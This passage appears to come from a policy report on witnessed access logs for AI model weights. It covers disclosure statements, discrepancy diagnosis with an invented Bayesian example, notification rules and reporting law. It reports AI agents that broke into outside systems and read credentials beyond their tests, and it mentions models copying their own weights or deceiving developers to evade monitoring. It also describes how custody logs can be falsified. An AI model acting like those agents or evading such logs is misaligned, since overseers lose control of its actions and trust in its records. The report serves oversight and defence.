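A single log is cheaper because the developer needs only one logging system and one set of witnesses. A better argument is that a log in daily use is harder to falsify. The security team uses it to investigate alarms, and the model's owner checks evaluations against it. To hide a transfer of the weights to a business partner, the leadership would have to deceive these people or let them in on it, and any of them could become a whistleblower. By contrast, a few loyal employees could falsify a log that existed only for the regulator.

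The objection is that a log built to catch intruders will end up being used as proof of the developer's honesty. Suppose a company's log needs signatures from three of five witnesses, two of the witnesses are friendly to the company, and there is no independent record to check the log against. After a rumor about a secret copy, the company announces that "five outside organizations witness our access log, which shows no unauthorized transfer". The statement is true, but it is no evidence against the rumor, because the company could have left the transfer out of the log. If a regulator cancelled an inspection because of the announcement, the log would have made matters worse.

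The same thing can happen without bad intent. Ojewale and colleagues explain that checking an audit trail's hashes shows that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", but a minister or journalist may well miss that qualification and think the timeline is simply complete.

Separate logs wouldn't prevent this, since the company could make the same announcement about a log it had labeled "for intruders only". It would help more to require a fixed statement alongside any public claim about the log. This one is invented:

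```
Covers          reads, copies, moves, decryptions and deletions of M,
                versions 1 to 3, since 1 March
Witnesses       seven, two of them paid by the developer
Cosignatures    five for each checkpoint
Compared with   the key custodian's record, in full, by the regulator
                the cloud host's traffic record, never
Not covered     weights already in a server's memory
```

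The witnesses could enforce the requirement by reserving a contractual right to contradict the developer publicly if it cites their signatures without the statement. They have a reason to do so, because their reputations would suffer if a custody record bearing their names turned out to be false.

The lines after "Compared with" matter most when the developer is the suspect. If the developer has nothing to enter there, a regulator should continue its inspections and treat the log as a tool for the developer's own security team, no matter how many witnesses have signed it.

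## Acting on a discrepancy whose cause is unknown

A witness usually can't tell from a discrepancy who caused it. If the log stops at 02:00, a disk may have failed, a thief may have disconnected the server, or an administrator may have switched it off, possibly on the chief executive's orders. Someone has to respond within hours, and a response meant to stop one culprit can help another. Warning the company promptly helps it deal with a thief, but if the company itself is responsible, the warning gives it time to delete the evidence.

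### Four discrepancies

The table lists what a plain fault and each suspect would probably leave behind.

| Discrepancy | Fault | Intruder | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness refuses a checkpoint | A lost reply, or a log server that restarted from an old backup | A changed or missing entry from around the time of a break-in | A changed entry about someone who can edit the log | Changed entries, and no outside copy to compare them with |
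| The log falls silent for 20 minutes | Other systems on the network fail too, and the delayed entries arrive later | Unusual outgoing traffic and gaps in the entry numbers | A change of settings under the insider's login | The same change, made on an order from above |
| The cloud host records a decryption that the log lacks | A matching log entry at the wrong time | A genuine login on an unfamiliar machine | The insider's usual machine, but no approval | An account that no engineer uses, perhaps at regular intervals |
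| An approved read goes to an unknown destination | A known server with a new address | An outside machine, while the approved server received nothing | A personal device or another project's server | A partner's data center, and a contract with that partner |

A refused checkpoint is often harmless. If the network loses the witness's reply, the witness will have recorded a newer checkpoint than the developer's software knows about, and it will refuse the next request. The software can then try again from the size the witness recorded. A refusal that survives the retry is more serious, and investigators can compare the log server's entries with the full copy that the developer keeps outside its network. A failing disk tends to leave unreadable text, while a forger leaves a readable entry with one convenient change, such as a different destination. The change suggests who gained from it, though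 a careful forger could choose one that incriminates a colleague.

The amount of data that could leave during a gap in the log depends on the connection speed. At 10 gigabits per second, 20 minutes is enough to copy all of model M. If the developer has capped the outgoing connection at one gigabit per second, only 150 gigabytes, or 15% of the model, can leave in that time. Once the log is back, the storage service should deliver the entries it numbered during the gap. If all of them arrive and the host's traffic counts look normal, the cause was probably a fault.

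Cloud hosts often run the service that decrypts their customers' files, so the host can have its own record of each decryption. If the host's clock is an hour slow, its record will have a decryption at 02:10 with no matching log entry, and the log will have an entry at 03:10 with no matching decryption. If the log omitted the decryption, only the first mismatch will appear.

The unknown destination is the most urgent of the four because the weights may still be leaving, so the storage service should stop the transfer before anyone looks for a cause. Suppose approval 118 lets engineer 207 copy M to server 40, but the storage service sent the weights to an address that isn't in the company's registry. If technicians replaced server 40's network card last week, the server may have a new address, and anyone who checks it will find the weights there. If the weights aren't there, someone redirected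 the transfer. It could have been the engineer, an intruder, or anyone else who can edit the list of server addresses.

Most clues to the cause are in other records, such as traffic counts, door-badge logs and settings files, and some systems overwrite these records within a day. Whoever finds the discrepancy should have them saved before anyone settles on an explanation.

### A worked update

Investigators can combine such clues with Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each cause, multiply it by the chance that the cause would produce the evidence they found, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are invented.

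The log receives no entries from 02:00 to 02:20. Based on past gaps, the investigators estimate a 90% chance that the cause is a fault, 5% that it is an intruder, 3% an insider and 2% the developer. Then the host reports that it decrypted model M at 02:10, and the log still has no entry for this after the delayed entries arrive.

Suppose the key service is designed to refuse all requests while the log is down. A fault would then leave an unmatched decryption only if the service also failed to refuse a request, say 1% of the time. An intruder might leave one 40% of the time, since some intruders would copy the weights from a server's memory instead. The investigators estimate 20% for an insider, who may have easier ways to get a copy, and 50% for the developer.

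```
cause        before    chance of this record    product    after
fault         90%               1%               0.009      20%
intruder       5%              40%               0.020      44%
insider        3%              20%               0.006      13%
developer      2%              50%               0.010      22%

total     0.045
```

Each figure in the last column is the product divided by the total. The probability of a fault has dropped from nearly certain to one in five, but no single suspect's probability reaches 50%. Different assumptions give very different results.

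| Assumption | Fault | Intruder | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the host's report | 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| The key service should refuse requests during a silence, as above | 20% | 44% | 13% | 22% |
| The same, but a fault leaves the record 5% of the time | 56% | 25% | 7% | 12% |
| The key service keeps working during a silence | 88% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| As above with refusal, but a guilty developer leaves the record only 5% of the time | 25% | 56% | 17% | 3% |
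| The key service should refuse, and the host reports no unmatched decryption | 93% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Raising the fault figure from 1% to 5% makes a fault the most likely explanation again. The developer should therefore disconnect the log on purpose a few times a year to measure how often the block fails.

If the key service keeps working after the log stops, the host's report does little to identify the cause. Suppose routine software has a 60% chance of decrypting M in any 20 minutes, and the log loses those entries. Then even a fault leaves an unmatched record 60% of the time. The figures for the suspects also rise, to 76%, 68% and 80%, because routine decryptions continue regardless of who stopped the log. All four causes are then about equally likely to leave the record. The same host provides much better evidence if the developer makes the key service stop when the log does.

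In the row where a guilty developer rarely leaves the record, its leadership is careful enough to save a copy of the weights before anyone encrypts them. The developer's share then rises only from 2% to 3%. That low figure follows from assuming that a guilty company would rarely leave the record, so a regulator shouldn't take it as a sign of innocence.

Investigators can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. If the host also reports a jump in outgoing traffic at 02:10, the second report deserves less weight than the first, because one faulty clock or one dishonest employee at the host could have produced both.

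The developer and its regulator will choose different probabilities. They could write them down during a drill, before a real case gives either of them a motive to adjust them. The probabilities are too rough to establish who is responsible, but they can justify precautions. A 44% chance of an intruder is reason enough to replace passwords and keys. A 13% chance of an insider is reason to keep the discrepancy from the log's administrator, and a 22% chance that the developer is responsible is reason to tell someone outside it. None of these steps does much harm if the cause turns out to be a fault.

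### Cases that cross the lines

The three suspects can overlap, so it helps to ask separately whose login was used, who used it and who wanted the result. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the safety and security chapter of the EU's code, groups suspects by their access instead. Its definition of insider threats covers senior management, disgruntled staff, industrial spies inside the company and models that copy out their own weights.

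An intruder who uses engineer 207's account leaves the same log entry as a dishonest engineer 207. The engineer could tell investigators at once if the login was stolen, but asking would alert a guilty engineer to the investigation. Investigators can first check records, without contacting the engineer, to see whether the engineer's badge opened a door that night and which machine sent the request. They can also force everyone on the project to log in again, which shuts out a thief without singling anyone out.

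An employee recruited by a foreign state has an insider's permissions and may have professional hackers helping from outside. The employee might make an approved read while the hackers disable the log. This produces two discrepancies at once, and if the break-in team investigates one while the staff misconduct team investigates the other, they could miss the connection. The state may also be threatening the employee's family, in which case the employee needs protection as well as investigation.

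When an administrator deletes entries on an executive's order, the evidence points to the administrator. If the company follows its usual procedure for insiders, security staff will report to management, and the executive will learn of the investigation. The administrator may be the best source of evidence, especially if the order was in writing. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The duty to share a report does not extend to any officer or director accused in it. A developer could apply the same exclusion to discrepancies.

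An AI agent that starts as an insider can end up behaving like an intruder. During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read stored credentials. If an agent used such credentials to read weights, the log would record the access under their owner's name, and the developer would need the agent's transcripts to clear that person. If the developer's leadership had seen alerts about the agent but told a regulator that only approved staff had opened the weights, the developer would become a suspect too.

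A witness can also lie, for example by announcing that it refused a checkpoint because the developer had rewritten the log. Others can ask it for the refused request and the earlier checkpoint, both signed by the developer, and repeat the check. If it can't produce them, it has given no reason to believe its claim. A host could also invent a decryption to embarrass a customer. If the developer's machines sign every request for a key and the host keeps the signed requests, the host can't invent a request without stealing a signing key.

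### Whom to tell first

An honest developer needs an early and private warning, because it can change keys and stop transfers faster than anyone else. If the suspect is an insider, that person must not hear of it. If the developer itself is the suspect, it must not be the only one to know. Nobody can satisfy all three demands by first working out which case applies, because that is what the investigation is for. The developer and the other parties therefore need to agree on a rule before anything happens. This one is invented:

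```
Sender       whoever finds the discrepancy: witness, host, key custodian or reader
First step   the host and the key custodian save their records
Recipients   the developer's head of security and a named outside body,
             at the same time
Method       a call to a duty officer at each, then one signed message to both
Contents     the type of discrepancy, the time and the entry numbers; no names
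Deadline     24 hours for an unmatched decryption or an unknown destination,
             72 hours for a refused checkpoint or a silence
If missed    the outside body may inspect, and may question other officers
Exception    if someone has found an undeclared copy of the weights,
             the outside body hears first and visits the site
```

The outside body could be a regulator or a government security institute. A company's auditor would be a poor choice if it reports only to the board.

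If a thief has broken in, the head of security learns of it as early as they would from a private warning, and the message gives the outside body too little information to help another thief. If the cause is a fault, the developer explains it and loses a few hours of staff time. "A software bug" should count as an explanation only if the developer reproduces the bug or shows a trace that would be hard to fake, such as the single flipped bit in the Yeti 2022 log.

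When the culprit is an insider, the rule depends on the head of security keeping quiet. If the head of security is the culprit, the outside body may still notice, because it can judge the explanation itself and ask another officer the same questions. It also learns of entries an administrator deleted on an executive's order, whatever the executive tells the staff.

The hardest case for the rule is a guilty developer, which gets its warning at the same moment as the outside body and can start deleting files. It can't delete the records at the host and the custodian, which already show the decryption, but it could wipe the server that received the weights. The exception in the rule helps only when someone has already found the copy. Giving the outside body a day's head start in every case would solve this problem, but an honest developer would then lose a day in which a thief might still be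 copying. If most guilty parties are intruders, as in the invented starting figures, equal notice seems the better choice. A regulator with other reasons to distrust a company could insist on being told first.

The rule also fails if the sender does not report the discrepancy. A host that depends on the developer for income may prefer to call the developer and wait. Automatic messages reduce this risk, and the outside body can test the system by arranging a false discrepancy without telling the host.

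The outside body would also soon stop reading discrepancies carefully if it received too many. Ten developers with two discrepancies a week each would produce 1,040 a year, and 936 of those would be faults if the 90% figure holds. A refused checkpoint that succeeds on the second attempt could go into a monthly count instead of prompting a call. The outside body should still look into a sudden rise in that count, since a company could use a run of apparent faults to hide misbehavior.

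Recent events suggest that telling only the developer is risky even when nobody there means to deceive. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. Sabin reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, weeks before the breach, and that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. An outside body would not have had a release date to meet, though it might have made the same mistake.

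### The Medicare notification

A breach in Australia, which did not involve model weights, shows how long a warning can take even when a company decides to give one. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and on June 19, 2026, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

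OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

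```
breach to OpenAI's internal record        up to 54 days
internal record to the email              at least 29 days
email to the prime minister's office      9 days
total                                     92 days
```

The prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI accounts for most of the delay, but a deadline for the developer would not have shortened the last nine days. The rule above therefore requires a call to a duty officer at the outside body, who must know whom to wake.

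The longest part of the delay, up to 54 days, passed before OpenAI recorded the breach internally. A legal deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten that part. A host that compares its records with the developer's log every night could find a missing decryption by the next morning, without waiting for the developer to search its own systems.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules in California, New York and the European Union cover some incidents involving weights.

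| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight incidents to report | Unauthorized access, modification or theft that results in death or bodily injury | The same | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights and models that copy out their own weights |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
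| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it happened | Five days from learning that the model was involved |
| If someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

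The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European deadline comes from the code, which is voluntary. The AI Act itself requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

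If a thief copied model M, the California and New York provisions on weights would not require the developer to report the theft unless it injured or killed someone, and the reporting deadline would not start until then. That could be months later, and it might be impossible to trace the harm to the stolen copy. An agent that altered the log to hide its own access might be reportable sooner, because both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

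California said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet its threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Herbosch argues that the breach was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

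The European code suits an unknown cause better. A developer that signs it must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved in a serious breach. The first report covers what happened, and the root-cause analysis can come later. The developer records anything it doesn't yet know. It sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal, the Commission also says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the developer judges for itself whether its suspicion is reasonable. In the worked example, the chance of misuse after the host's report was 80% under one set of assumptions and 12% under another, so a developer that would rather not report can choose the second set.

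Lying about custody costs far more in Europe than in California. For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, a 3% penalty is €600 million. In California, one false statement can cost at most $1 million, which is less than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the strictest audits.

The bans on false statements are also narrow. In California and New York, they apply to statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. That framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. A company that hid a copy while claiming to follow the framework might therefore break the law, but a false count of copies in a contract with a partner might not. Both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The European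 Commission's page on the penalty clause, *Article 101*, lists incorrect, incomplete or misleading information among the grounds for a fine. This ground applies to information that the Commission has formally requested, so the Commission has to know what to ask for.

The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that, as of December 6, the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

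All three systems rely mainly on the developer to report its own incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as relying on companies to disclose evidence while giving government the power to check it. The report adds that California still has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. In both states, members of the public may also report incidents, so a witness or cloud host could do so, but the authorities don't have to review these reports. California also protects employees responsible for handling these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general. Those protections use a wider definition of a weight incident, which includes damage to property. None of the three systems requires a host, key custodian or witness to tell anyone that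 its records don't match the developer's.

New York may be able to change this without a new law. Under the RAISE Act, the new office can consider further reporting requirements, and every large developer must give it three contacts to answer its inquiries. The office could require developers to include simultaneous notice in their contracts with hosts and witnesses. California would probably have to amend SB 53, which covers weight incidents only if they injure or kill someone.
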